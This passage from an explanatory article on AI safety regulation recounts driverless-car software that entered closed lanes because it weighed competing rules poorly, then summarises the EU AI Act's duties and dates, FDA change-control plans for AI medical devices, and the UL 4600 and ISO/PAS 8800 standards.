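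In both cases the software gave too much weight to a reasonable aim, either getting out of a bus's way or avoiding a hazard. Testing each rule separately would not reveal this, so testers need situations in which two rules conflict. Rivers reports no collisions or injuries from the 11 closed-lane incidents, so they could not have shown up in Waymo's impressive crash statistics.

### What the rules require

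The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness. Providers must state the accuracy in the instructions, monitor the systems after sale and report serious incidents. The Act, passed in 2024, set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for most of these duties, and 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest, so a company should check the current text of the Act for the dates that apply. Levy and Perl complain that neither the Act nor its counterparts elsewhere state an acceptable failure rate.

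In the US, a law in force since December 2022 lets medical device makers get future changes approved in advance. The maker submits a plan that lists the changes, the tests each must pass and the risks. Once the plan is approved, the maker can make those changes without a new application, but significant changes outside the plan still need one. FDA guidance from December 2024 explains how to write such a plan for AI. These plans suit a model that the maker retrains predictably on new data better than one that its supplier replaces without warning.

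Two standards deal with the argument for safety more directly. UL 4600, first published in 2020, covers autonomous products such as driverless cars. It requires a safety case and measurements that show whether the case still holds in use, but sets no minimum standard for driving performance. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI in road vehicles and extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, described earlier. Both are voluntary unless a regulator or a customer's contract requires them.
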